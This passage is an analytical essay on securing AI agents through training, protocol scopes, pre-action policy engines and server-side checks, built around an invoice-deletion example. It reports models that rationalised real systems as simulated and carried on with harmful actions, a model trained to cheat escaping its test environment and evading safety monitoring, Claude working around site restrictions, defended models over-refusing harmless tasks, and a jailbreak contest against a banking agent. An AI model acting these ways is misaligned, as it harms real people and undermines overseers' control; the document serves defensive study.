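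Anthropic concluded that the models had shown two faults, which it calls biased reasoning and recklessness. Biased reasoning means interpreting evidence in ways that justify carrying on, and recklessness means being willing to keep pursuing the task even when that could do harm.

The evidence is strongest for Claude Mythos 5, which repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. Anthropic showed the evidence it had seen, one piece at a time, to copies of the model that hadn't been working on the task, and they were much more likely to recognize a real system. Anthropic also reran parts of the incident with clearer signs that the systems were real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly carried on, stopping only when the signs were unambiguous.

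Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognized its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorized targeting the company, the model went ahead much less often.

These results expose a weakness in trained constraints. A rule such as "don't harm real systems" fails if the model reasons its way into treating a real system as fake. The invoice job depends on a similar judgment. Its stakes are much lower, and Anthropic considers such behavior unlikely in ordinary use, but an agent focused on finishing the job could decide too readily that `supplier_2017.pdf` is an old invoice. A model's explanation of its behavior isn't conclusive evidence of its reasons, either. Anthropic at first accepted that its models believed they were in a simulation, but now thinks it made that claim too strongly.

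The same reasoning can mislead a second model that reads it. One of Anthropic's monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's written reasoning led it to conclude that the systems were simulated. The classifier in Claude Code, which isn't given the agent's explanations, would have blocked two of the three incidents Anthropic checked.

Newer models do better, but not well enough to settle the question. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so it is hard to know what they would do on a real system. Anthropic found no sign in the incidents that its models had pursued goals of their own or tried to hide what they did.

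Anthropic didn't find a single cause, though it did find that more alignment training reduces biased reasoning. It suspects that flawed training tasks contributed. To test this, it trained a model on 80 tasks it could pass by cheating. In simulations, that model broke out of its test environment and tried to get around safety monitoring in order to score well. Anthropic's public models did nothing as severe in the same simulations. All this left the company less sure of its models, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low".

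### What a service can assume about an unknown agent

The server for the firm's drive usually can't determine how the agent calling it was trained. If MCP added a field for the model's name, the server couldn't verify it, just as it couldn't verify a field for the user's approval.

Even an accurate model name would not fully establish which constraints apply. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one model under two names, with stronger safeguards around Fable. Anthropic also has specialized models that its constitution doesn't fully fit. If a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with enough computing power can train its constraints away. The host also decides what instructions to give the model and how to label the text from invoices.

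A service that is open to everyone also can't rely on the average agent. If a share wᵢ of its visitors use model i, and planted instructions succeed against that model at rate pᵢ, the overall rate is

p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ.

Suppose that nine in ten visitors to a service use agents against which 0.09 percent of attacks succeed, and the rest use agents against which 19.03 percent succeed. Overall, about 2 percent of attacks succeed, and 96 percent of those are against the weaker agents. Better training at one company does little for the service unless the other companies improve too.

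The drive's server should therefore assume that an unknown agent may send any request its token permits. The worker's firm can assume more, because it chooses both the model and the host. It could copy its drive, put a few current contracts among the old invoices in the copy, and count how many contracts the agent deletes. If the agent deletes none over many trials, the firm has a reason to trust it with this job, at least until the developer releases a new version of the model.

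## What the model can know and what the protocol can know

A firm can measure how often an agent deletes a contract by testing it on a copy of the drive. But *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (Li and Zhao, 2026) argues that training can't secure an agent's actions at all, because the model lacks the information it would need about what the user has allowed and where an instruction came from. By contrast, a server enforcing a protocol can check exactly what a token permits, but nothing in the request shows whether `supplier_2017.pdf` is an old invoice or a current contract.

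### The argument that training can't secure actions

Li and Zhao begin by distinguishing harmful text from harmful actions. A defamatory article does the same damage whoever asked for it. The harm is some function h(out(a)) of the text out(a) that a model writes, so a developer can label examples of harmful text and train the model to refuse to write it.

The harm in an action depends on facts outside the text. Let auth(a) be the authority that action a exercises and A the authority that the user granted. The action is over-privileged when

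auth(a) ⊄ A.

A call that deletes a file in `/contracts` differs from one that deletes a file in `/invoices` only in its path. One of them is wrong only because of the firm's decision about what the agent may touch. The origin of an instruction matters in the same way, since "send the folder to this address" is a normal request when it comes from the office worker but an attempted theft when it appears in the small print of an invoice.

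Li and Zhao therefore set three conditions for a safe action:

| Condition | Holds when | In the invoice job |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Competence, C(a) | The action accomplishes what the user intended | The agent deletes the old invoices |
| Restraint, R(a) | auth(a) ⊆ A | It uses no authority that the firm withheld |
| Resistance, B(a) | The action doesn't serve a malicious or injected instruction | It ignores the small print |

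The paper defines action alignment as meeting all three conditions, C(a) ∧ R(a) ∧ B(a). Deleting the contract fails on competence but meets restraint, because the agent has permission to delete files in that folder.

Many safety tests record only whether a model refuses malicious requests and complies with harmless ones. Two agents that delete the old invoices get the same score on such a test, even if one used a tool limited to their folder and the other used a tool that could delete everything on the drive. This criticism is right regardless of the rest of the argument.

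The paper also makes two stronger claims. The first is that safety training can leave a model less safe than before. The second is that no training on inputs and outputs can teach a model action safety, because the input contains neither the grant nor the origin of an instruction, so the model can learn only surface patterns that tend to accompany attacks. Li and Zhao want a program outside the model to compare each action with the grant. They even see a case for removing the defenses trained into models, since in their view these mostly reduce the models' ability.

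### Where the numbers come from

The evidence comes from three studies that Li and Zhao also worked on.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, tested two open models, Llama 3 and Mistral, before and after training against prompt injection with two published methods, StruQ and SecAlign. When a prompt contained two harmless exam questions, the trained models often refused the second, apparently because attacks in the training data tend to come late in a prompt. Adding a word common in attacks, such as "override", raised refusals of harmless prompts by up to 50 percent. Accuracy on a range of reasoning tests fell by up to 40 percent.

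*The Autonomy Tax* (Li and Zhao, 2026) ran similar models as agents on 97 tasks from AgentDojo. Many of the trained models failed before they had read any tool results. One, asked to find a quarterly report in a folder, replied that it couldn't access files, although it had tools for that. The software around the model treated each refusal as an error and retried until the agent had used all ten of its steps.

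*FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten leading models without any such added defense. For each of 600 requests in the first test, the model chose one of 20 skills, which are written instructions for a kind of task. In the second, it received a skill's full document and chose tools for 1,543 requests. Broader skills and tools could often do the same job with fewer arguments, which could lead a model to choose them over narrower ones.

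| Figure that Li and Zhao cite | What the underlying study measured |
| --- | --- |
| Models reject up to 90% of harmless tasks placed late in a prompt | Llama 3 with StruQ refused 90.0% of second questions from one exam set. The original model refused 4.0%. |
| Defended agents fail at the first step on 47–77% of harmless tasks, against 3% | This covers four of five defended versions. The fifth, Meta SecAlign, failed on 5.2%. |
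| Timeouts rise from 13% to as much as 99% | The 13% is the original Llama 3, and the 99% is Mistral with SecAlign. The original Mistral timed out on 49.5%. |
| A defended model carries out 78% of attacks such as a fake "test" of account deletion | Llama 3 with StruQ did so on one category of a selected set. The original model carried out 22%. |
| The strongest model picks too broad a skill more than one time in three | Claude Opus 4.7 did so on 35.5% of requests. |
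| Under 15% of requests get least-privilege behavior from start to finish | This is an estimate for Claude Opus 4.7, 54.8% × 26.1% = 14.3%, from two separate sets of requests. |
| Models abstain on under 1.5% of cases | This holds for six of ten models in the second test. GPT-5.4 took no action on 22.8%. |

Several of these figures are weaker than they look. The jump from 13 to 99 percent compares two different models, and for Mistral alone the timeouts doubled. The selection of attacks behind the 78 percent is a bigger problem. The researchers included 160 of the 289 attacks because an undefended model had refused them and a defended one had complied. *The Autonomy Tax* presents the set as a way to find kinds of failure, and it does establish that training can backfire, but not how often. On the same set, StruQ slightly improved Mistral's detection of attacks, from 12.8 to 18.0 percent.

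The loss of ability isn't inevitable either. Agents with Meta SecAlign finished 85.6 percent of the tasks, compared with 86.6 percent for the original Llama 3. All the models in that study were also small, with seven or eight billion parameters.

The estimate of under 15 percent counts choices that were too narrow as misses, as well as those that were too broad. If only excess counts, the same method gives 0.645 × 0.528, so Claude Opus 4.7 would avoid excess at both stages on about 34 percent of requests, which is still poor. But a model can use more authority than a task needs without exceeding what the user granted. In the first test, nobody had forbidden the broader skills, and the prompt didn't ask for the narrowest one.

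### What a host can tell the model

Nobody can judge an action from the model's output alone, but a model chooses its actions from its input, and the host decides much of what that input contains. If the host adds a statement g of what the agent may do, the model can compare auth(a) with g. The host can also label each piece of text with its source.

Li and Zhao reject labels as circular, arguing that someone must find the malicious text before labeling it. But a host can give Meta SecAlign's special role for untrusted input to everything a tool returns, without knowing whether any of it is malicious. In an experiment in *The Autonomy Tax* that did this, the agent completed 89.7 percent of its tasks. The paper counts it as a failure that the model never refused or warned anyone, although about a quarter of the tasks contained phrases that resembled attacks. But an agent that ignores such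 a phrase and finishes the job has done what the worker wants. The experiment didn't measure whether the agent would have obeyed a real attack.

In a separate test of single prompts, labeling the attacks as untrusted raised the share that Meta SecAlign refused from 68.0 to 79.6 percent, which only matched the undefended model's rate. The 0.09 percent attack success rate against recent Claude models suggests that other training has worked far better. Those models may also have learned surface patterns, but if so, the patterns covered nearly every attack in that test.

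But telling a model its limits doesn't make it keep to them. The second *FORTIS* test supplied the information that Li and Zhao call missing. One skill document, for instance, stated that the skill could not modify, move, delete or create files. The ten models still failed on 45.2 to 66.6 percent of requests, and on 71.1 to 96.0 percent of those near the edge of what the skill allowed. These rates are worrying even though some of the failures were minor. The benchmark counts any tool outside the smallest sufficient set as excess, even one that the skill permits.

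This result undermines Li and Zhao's explanation but supports their remedy. If models overreached because they lacked information about the limits, putting the limits in writing should have fixed most of the problem. Instead, written limits seem to influence the models without reliably constraining them. Developers might be able to fix this through training, and *FORTIS* names training objectives as one place to address it. Until someone does, a firm that needs a limit to hold has to enforce it outside the model.

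A model also can't verify that g equals A. The host may supply an outdated list of permissions, or drop the list when the conversation grows too long. Sometimes A doesn't exist in any usable form. The worker never decided how old an "old" invoice is, so a program outside the model couldn't look it up either. Li and Zhao acknowledge this by listing how to specify authority first among their open problems.

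### What the server can't tell from the request

Suppose the agent sends the drive two deletion requests, one for an invoice from 2017 and one for the contract. Each request is a message m that contains the tool's name, its arguments and a token. A rule in the protocol amounts to a function d(m) that returns "allow" or "refuse". The two messages differ only in the path, so d can treat them differently only if someone who knows what the files are has already listed the paths. The server could open the files, but then it would be evaluating their contents, which is well beyond what a protocol specifies.

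Network engineers faced a similar choice about where to put a function. Saltzer, Reed and Clark (1984), in *End-to-End Arguments in System Design*, observed that a network can't fully provide some functions by itself, because they depend on things that only the applications at the two ends of a connection know. Their main example is copying a file from one computer to another without damage:

1. A program on the first computer reads the file from its disk.
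2. The program hands the file to the network, which splits it into packets.
3. The network carries the packets to the second computer.
4. A program there puts the file back together.
5. That program writes the file to its own disk.

Errors can occur at every step. A disk can return bad data, and a program can make a faulty copy. A perfectly reliable network removes only the errors in step 3. So the receiving program should read the finished file back from its disk, compute a checksum (a short code that changes if the data does), and send the checksum to the sender for comparison. With this check, the network doesn't have to be perfect.

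Saltzer and colleagues describe what happened at MIT when programmers relied on the network to catch errors. The network checked each packet as it traveled between gateways, but not while it sat inside one. A faulty gateway swapped two bytes about once in every million bytes, and over time it corrupted source files of an operating system. The owners had to repair the files by hand from old printed listings. A firm that relies on scopes to protect its contracts makes a similar mistake, because a valid token rules out only one of the ways a deletion can go wrong.

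Their discussion of delivery receipts applies even more directly. The ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet, confirmed each message's arrival, but this was of little use to applications, which needed confirmation that the other computer had acted on the message. In the invoice job, the server can report that it deleted `supplier_2017.pdf`, but not that this was the right file to delete.

The lower layers can still help. If a network loses one message in a hundred, a file of 100 messages arrives complete only about 37 percent of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰), so making the network more reliable saves many retries. Similarly, an agent that misjudges one file in a thousand, independently each time, has an 18 percent chance of wrongly deleting at least one of 200 files. A narrow scope keeps those errors inside one folder, though it doesn't improve the agent's judgment.

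The analogy fails in two places. A program can repeat a failed file transfer, but it can't recall a leaked spreadsheet, so the check on an agent has to come before the action. The programs at both ends of a file transfer also work toward the same result, whereas a hijacked agent works for somebody else. Saltzer and colleagues considered this second problem. They wanted applications to encrypt their own data, but noted that a network which encrypts everything adds a firewall against a program that deliberately sends out information. Scopes are a firewall of this kind, so the end-to-end argument isn't a reason to avoid them, only a reason not to expect them to recognize a contract.

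### Authorizing one call before it runs

The host has more information than the server. It has the worker's request, the proposed call and the results from every server in the session, and its code doesn't follow instructions written in an invoice. *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026) checks the record of such a session for three kinds of violation: use of an unauthorized tool, access to a resource outside the agent's scope, and unauthorized disclosure. Opening the payroll files would be the second kind, and emailing the folder to an outsider would be the third. Deleting the contract falls under a separate category, whether the agent acted on the correct object, and an auditor needs to know which object was correct to judge that.

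Checking a call before it runs is often called pre-action authorization. Uchibeke (2026), in *Before the Tool Call*, describes a design for it named the Open Agent Passport (OAP). The passport is a signed credential that lists what an agent may do and within what limits. A separate policy states the rules for each kind of action. For the worker's agent, the relevant parts might look like this, in simplified notation:

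```json
{
  "passport": {
    "status": "active",
    "capabilities": ["file.read", "file.delete", "message.send"],
    "limits": { "allowed_recipients": ["worker@firm.example"] }
  },
  "rule_for_message.send": {
    "condition": "recipient NOT IN limits.allowed_recipients",
    "result": "deny"
  }
}
```

Suppose the agent has read the planted instruction and proposes to email the folder to an outside address. OAP handles the call as follows:

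1. The host pauses the call before it reaches any server and passes it to the policy engine.
2. The engine verifies the passport's signature and confirms that the passport is active.
3. It looks for the capability, here sending messages, in the passport. If the capability is missing, it denies the call.
4. It finds the policy for that capability. If there is none, it denies the call.
5. It compares the passport's assurance level with the policy's minimum. The level reflects how thoroughly the issuer checked who is behind the agent, from an unverified statement up to bank records.
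6. It tests each rule in turn. The outside address isn't on the list of recipients, so the engine denies the call here.
7. If no rule had applied, the engine would have checked whether the passport requires a person's approval, and otherwise allowed the call.
8. It signs a record of the decision, whatever the outcome.

No language model takes part in the decision, so the same call, passport and policy always produce the same result. The rules contain only comparisons and membership tests, so the engine always finishes. Uchibeke measured a median of 53 milliseconds for the online version, excluding network time, and 174 milliseconds for a local one. These delays are small compared with most tool calls. The first version can't yet refer a call to a person, although its specification provides for this. It also judges each call separately, so an agent could make several small transfers that together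 exceed what its owner would have allowed.

Uchibeke's company also ran a public contest in which people tried to talk an AI banking agent into unauthorized transfers. At the easiest level, where the policy permitted almost anything, 74.6 percent of 788 attempts succeeded. At the hardest level, none of 879 did, and nobody claimed the $5,000 prize. In several sessions participants persuaded the model, but the engine refused the transfer.

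The comparison is weaker evidence about policies than it seems. At the hardest level, the passport had no capabilities and a spending limit of $0, so the policy would have refused a legitimate transfer too. The zero shows that the engine ran and that talking to the model didn't get around it, but not how well a policy can separate good transfers from bad ones when the agent has real work to do. The model also contributed at the easiest level, where it declined to attempt a transfer in 202 cases, while the permissive policy stopped five. Uchibeke, who founded the company that develops OAP, also notes that the participants chose their own levels.

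### A box around the agent

In *Agent Safety is a Box*, Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services who works on policy for agents, would put the check outside the agent's software. He describes a cloud setup in which the agent runs in an isolated environment whose only connection to the outside is a gateway. The gateway determines which tools the agent has and applies a policy to each call. OAP depends on the host to submit every call to the engine, whereas in Brooker's design the network blocks any route around the gateway.

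Brooker values alignment and careful prompting because they help agents succeed, but considers them insufficient for safety. People use agents because agents can get around unanticipated obstacles, and it is hard to keep that ability while also proving what an agent won't think of. A fixed limit outside the agent avoids this conflict. If the gateway allows only one refund per order, and never more than the purchase price, the company knows its maximum loss without studying the latest prompt injection.

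Ng, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract*, take a similar view and add a second half to it. Their contract has a preventive side, which blocks dangerous actions, and an evidential side, which refuses to accept a task as finished until there is proof. The host records each event eᵢ with a hash that also covers the hash before it,

hᵢ = H(eᵢ, hᵢ₋₁),

so that changing an earlier event invalidates every later hash. The proof has to be something a program can check without trusting the model, such as a test that passes when the host runs it again. The agent's own statement that it has finished doesn't count.

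In the invoice job, the host could compare the drive before and after, and reject a summary that left out a deleted file. The worker would then see `supplier_2017.pdf` on the list, but the file would already be gone unless the host had also required that the deletion be reversible. Ng and colleagues suggest reversibility as one of the conditions for changes to a database.

Evidence checks of this kind seem to be rare. Ng and colleagues examined 12 public agent systems and found that only two documented anything like them. They also collected 52 incidents involving agents and language models and judged which part of the software around the model could have prevented or reduced the harm in each. This is a reasonable way to find missing safeguards, but it can't show that training matters less, because a list of incidents leaves out every case in which a well-trained model refused to do the damage.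 The researchers also relied on their own judgment, after the fact, of what would have helped.

They argue more convincingly that when someone gets around a formal rule, the violation is visible and engineers can often fix the rule within hours, while a flaw in what a model learned from its rewards can go unnoticed and get worse with further training. But a rule that is too loose also fails without a visible violation. If the policy allows deletions in the invoice folder, the log will record the deletion of the contract as an authorized action.

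### The policy has to be right

David, Guarnieri and Gervais (2026), in *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems*, study a monitor outside the model for agents that test websites for weaknesses. The monitor receives each proposed effect, such as a web request, together with the history so far. It allows the effect only if the target is in scope, the policy allows that kind of effect, nothing specifically forbids it, the budget isn't exhausted, and any declared disclosure goes to an approved recipient. They prove that if every effect passes through the monitor, the whole sequence satisfies the policy, even if an attacker controls the model completely. They verified the core of the proof with Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. Because the monitor receives the history, it can also enforce limits on totals, which the first version of OAP can't.

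The theorem takes the policy as given, and mistakes in writing it fall outside the guarantee. Let P be the set of actions that the policy permits, W the set that the user would want, and E the set that the agent carries out. A working monitor ensures that

E ⊆ P.

It doesn't ensure that P ⊆ W. Any action in P but not in W can still do harm, and any action in W but not in P is useful work that the monitor blocks. A policy of zero capabilities, like the one at the hardest level of Uchibeke's contest, makes P empty, which prevents the harm but also blocks all of the useful work.

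Even a careful brief leaves gaps between P and W. In David and colleagues' example, an agent must test all subdomains of one company's website, with at most 10,000 requests of two harmless types. This leaves open whether the agent may test a subdomain that another company hosts, or follow a redirect to a different domain. Their sample policy lets the agent make the request that returns the redirect, but not follow it. A person reading the brief might have decided otherwise, but the monitor needs one exact answer in advance.

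Brooker's example also shows that a policy can lose important conditions when someone writes it as code. His sample policy allows any refund under $500 without checking the purchase price or earlier refunds, so on its own it would permit a $499 refund on a $30 order. He offers it only to illustrate the notation. A fuller policy could include both checks if the gateway had the order's price and history, but someone has to notice that they are missing. Amazon's service can also translate policies from ordinary language, which puts a language model back into the process. But a person can review the translation once, before the agent starts, instead of judging hundreds of calls.

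For the worker's request, a programmer might write "delete files in the invoice folder dated before 2020", but the contract meets that description. Adding "whose type is invoice" helps only if the drive records each document's type and whoever saved the contract didn't record it as an invoice. Without reliable records, the worker or a model has to read the file and decide.

Removing a model's trained caution once a check is in place, as Li and Zhao contemplate for defenses against injection, would therefore be a mistake. If the agent's authority covers the whole folder, a planted instruction to delete this year's invoices along with the old ones would stay within it. Li and Zhao would also have the check consider where an instruction came from, but they list tracking that origin through several tools as another open problem. Until someone solves it, the model's resistance may be the only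 protection for this year's invoices.

Some designs combine the two. *HASTE* (2026) automatically generated the software around agents and revised it in response to new attacks. The resulting software consistently paired written guidance for the model with rules that code enforces. One pattern requires the agent to inspect the relevant records before it changes anything. Another allows a sensitive action only if the system's own data supports the details, not just someone's claim. For the invoice job, the host could refuse to delete `supplier_2017.pdf`, or any other file, until the agent has opened it. Code can confirm that the agent opened the file, but the agent's ability to recognize a current contract still depends on its training.

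## Actions that neither layer covers

A check on an agent's calls works only if the calls reach it. David and colleagues' proof, for instance, assumes that every effect passes through the monitor. But the office worker's agent may have ways to delete an invoice other than MCP. Training applies to all of them, as long as the model still has the constraint. Neither layer limits an agent that has lost the constraint and acts outside the protocol.

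### Complete mediation

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight design principles for protecting information on shared computers. One of them, complete mediation, requires a system to check that every access to every object is authorized. Saltzer and Schroeder considered it the main foundation of a protection system and applied it to startup, recovery and maintenance as well as normal operation.

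For agents, the principle requires a foolproof way to identify the source of every request. Designers should also be cautious about reusing the result of an earlier check, because the person's authority may have changed since.

An access token records the result of an earlier check. If the firm withdraws the worker's access to a folder at noon, a token issued at 11:30 may still open it, unless the drive also checks her current permissions. Many Claude Code users have standing rules that let them skip prompts for whole classes of commands, and these rules have the same weakness.

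MCP doesn't provide complete mediation. It makes authorization optional, but even a mandatory check would cover only requests that arrive as MCP messages. The firm's drive might have four routes to the same folder:

| Route to the invoice folder | What limits the agent there |
| --- | --- |
| The drive's MCP server | The token's scopes, if the server requires a token |
| The drive's own programming interface | The permissions of the key that the agent holds |
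| The drive's website, in the worker's logged-in browser | Whatever the worker herself may do |
| A synchronized copy on her laptop, through the command line | The laptop's file permissions |

If Pᵢ is the set of actions that route i permits, an agent with k routes can carry out any action in

P₁ ∪ P₂ ∪ … ∪ Pₖ.

Removing deletion from the MCP route changes nothing if the website still allows it. Suppose instead that the drive itself checks each operation, whichever route it came by, and permits only the set S. The agent is then limited to

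(P₁ ∪ P₂ ∪ … ∪ Pₖ) ∩ S,

which stays within S even if somebody adds a fifth route next year.

How much this helps depends on whose permissions the drive checks. If the agent acts under the worker's account, S is everything she may do, including deleting contracts. The firm can make S much smaller by giving the agent its own account, limited to the invoice folder. But the firm then has to keep the agent out of her browser and synchronized files, since both use her account.

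Saltzer and Schroeder thought that a mechanism people can deliberately bypass helps prevent mistakes but offers little protection against an attacker. By that standard, an optional protocol is still worth having, because when the agent uses MCP, a narrow scope stops it from opening the payroll folder by mistake. But the distinction between mistakes and attacks is less clear for agents, because an agent that tries another route after a refusal can bypass a safeguard by honest mistake.

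The firm may not notice the other routes until then. As Saltzer and Schroeder point out, normal use rarely reveals an unwanted access path, because normal users don't try it. If an agent used MCP throughout its trials, the firm would learn nothing about what it could do through the website.

### Amazon and an agent in the customer's browser

Amazon has spent more than a year trying to keep out a shopping agent that uses no agreed agent protocol. The agent is the assistant in Comet, a browser made by the AI company Perplexity. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, describes how it works:

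1. The customer asks the assistant to find or buy something on Amazon.
2. The assistant takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers.
3. Those servers send back instructions for navigating the site.
4. The assistant follows them in the browser on the customer's computer, which requests each page from Amazon as usual.

Amazon's servers therefore receive requests from a logged-in customer's browser. The requests carry no token identifying the agent and no scope that separates viewing products from buying them. Amazon can verify the account but can't tell whether a person or a program is operating it, so it lacks the foolproof identification that complete mediation requires.

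Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025, alleging that its assistant entered customers' accounts without identifying itself as an AI agent and in violation of Amazon's terms of service. According to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, the complaint also alleges that Amazon put up a technical barrier in August 2025 and that Perplexity restored access within a day.

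On 9 March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to stop accessing Amazon while the case went on, reasoning that Amazon hadn't authorized the access, even if its customers had. On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, vacated that order.

The appeal depended on who had "accessed" Amazon's computers. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, covers people who intentionally access a computer without authorization. As the law firm Cooley explains in *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the judges held that the customer had accessed Amazon's computers with the assistant's help, and that Perplexity had not, because its servers never communicated directly with Amazon's. Amazon's claim under a similar California law failed for the same reason.

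The ruling concerns only whether Amazon was likely to win on the evidence so far, and it leaves open claims based on contract. A court might rule differently on an agent with more autonomy, or one whose maker's servers contact the shop directly.

Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, but the court left the ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The case is now back in the district court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, notes that Amazon now relies on contract law instead of hacking law.

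Saltzer and Schroeder list contracts among the external mechanisms that can supply some of the protection a computer doesn't. A contract gives Amazon grounds to sue after the fact, but it doesn't check any request. That may be enough for a disputed purchase, but a lawsuit comes too late to keep a salary spreadsheet from leaking.

Amazon has also enforced its rule directly by blocking Muse, Meta's new AI assistant. It began the block the evening before it filed the amended complaint, after Meta had declined to remove Amazon from the service. Customers who sent Muse to shop there saw a notice that an unauthorized agent was violating Amazon's conditions of use. Amazon says that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details, while Meta says that Muse can't see passwords. Amazon needed neither a shared protocol nor a court order to block Muse, but its allegations about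 Comet suggest that such a block may not last.

Saltzer and Schroeder recommended refusing access by default and listing the exceptions. The firm can do this for its drive by allowing only programs it has approved. This is harder for a public shop like Amazon, which has to admit browsers it has never seen because most of them belong to customers. It can exclude only the agents it recognizes.

It is also not obvious that Amazon should be able to exclude these agents. The Knight First Amendment Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union filed a brief opposing Amazon's reading of the hacking laws. The appeals court found Amazon's evidence of harm weak because it rested partly on the possibility that the assistant would not pick the best product or price. Amazon also complains that agents bypass the personalized parts of its shopping pages, which is at least partly a commercial concern.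 The owner of a server decides what its checks enforce, and may use them for purposes other than safety.

### Gaps in the protocols and between them

Agreed protocols can also have gaps. *AgentRFC* (Zheng and Zhang, 2026) examines MCP, A2A, ANP and two protocols that share the abbreviation ACP. One of the ACPs, which connects coding agents to editors, lets an agent read and write files directly in any location and makes asking for permission optional.

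Their method has five steps:

1. They extracted every clause in a protocol's documents that affects behavior, and recorded whether it was a requirement, a recommendation or merely an option. MCP yielded 37 clauses.
2. They turned the clauses into a model in TLA+, a formal language for describing how a system can move from one state to the next. The model keeps the protocol's own steps apart from ordinary events, such as an expiring credential, and from an attacker's actions.
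3. They wrote 11 security principles as conditions that must hold in every state. One requires a user's explicit consent to sensitive operations, and another requires a record of every operation.
4. A program called a model checker explored every state that a small version of the system could reach. If a state broke a condition, the program returned the steps that led there.
5. They replayed these steps against real software, in 42 tests.

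The specifications produced 33 violations. Checking five protocols against 11 principles would take 55 checks, but the paper mentions only seven for one of the ACPs, so the failure rate may be higher than 33 in 55.

A "violation" doesn't necessarily mean that anyone broke a rule. Zheng and Zhang sort their findings by what the specification demanded:

| What the specification demanded | Example |
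| --- | --- |
| A requirement | MCP servers must sanitize tool outputs, but the reference software did no sanitizing |
| A recommendation | MCP recommends the user's consent |
| Nothing, though the researchers think it should | A2A doesn't limit what an agent may delegate onward |
| Nothing, because a whole layer is incomplete | ANP barely defines its message format |

Only the first row is a breach of the standard, and even there it isn't clear what sanitizing would mean for ordinary prose. The other rows are arguments for stricter specifications. Some may be out of date. The paper cites the November 2024 version of MCP, and one of its principles requires servers to revoke credentials when a session closes, but the current version has no sessions.

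The models are small, with two or three agents and two capabilities. A violation in a small model is still a valid counterexample, but a pass wouldn't prove much about a large system. Zheng and Zhang are withholding their full results, including those from real software, until they have disclosed the flaws to the people responsible.

They then built five models of protocols working together, often through a bridge (a program that passes requests from one protocol to another). Twenty of the 21 conditions failed. None of these failures would appear in an analysis of one protocol alone.

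One such action is deleting a file without consent. Suppose one protocol requires a person's approval before an agent deletes a file, while another lets an agent request the same deletion with no approval step. If a firm joins the two with a bridge, a deletion requested through the second protocol can go ahead without anyone approving it. The bridge becomes a confused deputy, a program that misuses its authority on another's behalf, even though everyone involved may have followed the specifications.

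The 20 failures were very likely, because the models include bridges that an attacker can compromise and none of the specifications sets security rules for bridges. But the result shows why stricter wording in MCP wouldn't be enough. The firm would also need a rule for the bridge, which belongs to neither protocol.

### The matching gaps in models

A trained disposition could in principle cover every gap described so far, because it also applies in the browser and on the far side of a bridge, but the model may no longer have that disposition.

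Anyone who downloads an open-weight model, meaning one with published weights, can train its constraints away with far less data than the original training took. In 2023, Qi and colleagues found that a handful of harmful examples undid much of the safety training in Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo. Further training on harmless data also weakened it somewhat, so a firm that trains an open model on its own invoices might accidentally make it less cautious. Those models are old, and the tests measured harmful text rather than actions, but the underlying weakness remains because whoever holds the weights controls any further training.

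A license can forbid people to remove the constraints, but it is another contract. The developer can't enforce it through the weights and may never learn that someone has broken it.

The service receiving the request can't tell the difference either. A developer that runs agents on its own machines could sign their requests so that a server could verify who sent them. That would help well-run agents get access, but it wouldn't identify the others, because a retrained model working in an ordinary browser would send no signature, just like a person. The caller might even be a simple script that doesn't use a model, so training at AI companies wouldn't affect it.

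Models that keep their training also have gaps. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that Claude sometimes worked around a restriction instead of stopping, with minimal real-world impact. According to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026), Anthropic then cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. That change removed the route for these workarounds, so it doesn't depend on whether later training succeeds.

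### Which gaps another layer can close

If only one layer is missing, the other can still constrain the agent. If the drive has a website but no MCP server, a careful model may still leave the contract alone. If someone has trained the model to stop being careful, a token limited to the invoice folder restricts it as much as it would any other model.

| Gap | What can close it |
| --- | --- |
| The agent has a route outside MCP | The model's training, often; a sandbox around the agent, if its operator uses one; the drive's own check |
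| A bridge leaves out an approval step | A check by the bridge's operator, or a server that demands its own proof of approval |
| Someone has removed the model's constraints | Scopes and other server checks |
| An unknown agent without constraints uses a person's logged-in session | Only the server that owns the resource |

In the last case, the host could block dangerous calls or keep the agent out of the browser, but the person who retrains a model usually also chooses the host. That person can therefore remove both the model's constraint and the host's check, even though the drive belongs to somebody else.

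The relevant server is the one that holds the files. A third-party MCP connector is just another route to the drive, and its checks don't apply to access through the website.

Even the drive can't reliably detect an agent in the worker's session. But it could require her to confirm large deletions on her phone, where the agent has no access, and it could limit how many files any account may delete in an hour. Both measures would slow her down when she is working without an agent, so the firm would have to reserve them for actions that do serious damage.

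A deletion limit and a list of files for review wouldn't reliably save the contract `supplier_2017.pdf`, since a single deletion falls below any sensible limit and the reviewer might overlook one name in a long list. But if the drive keeps deleted files for 30 days, the firm can recover the contract within that time, whichever route the agent took to delete it and however its developer trained it.

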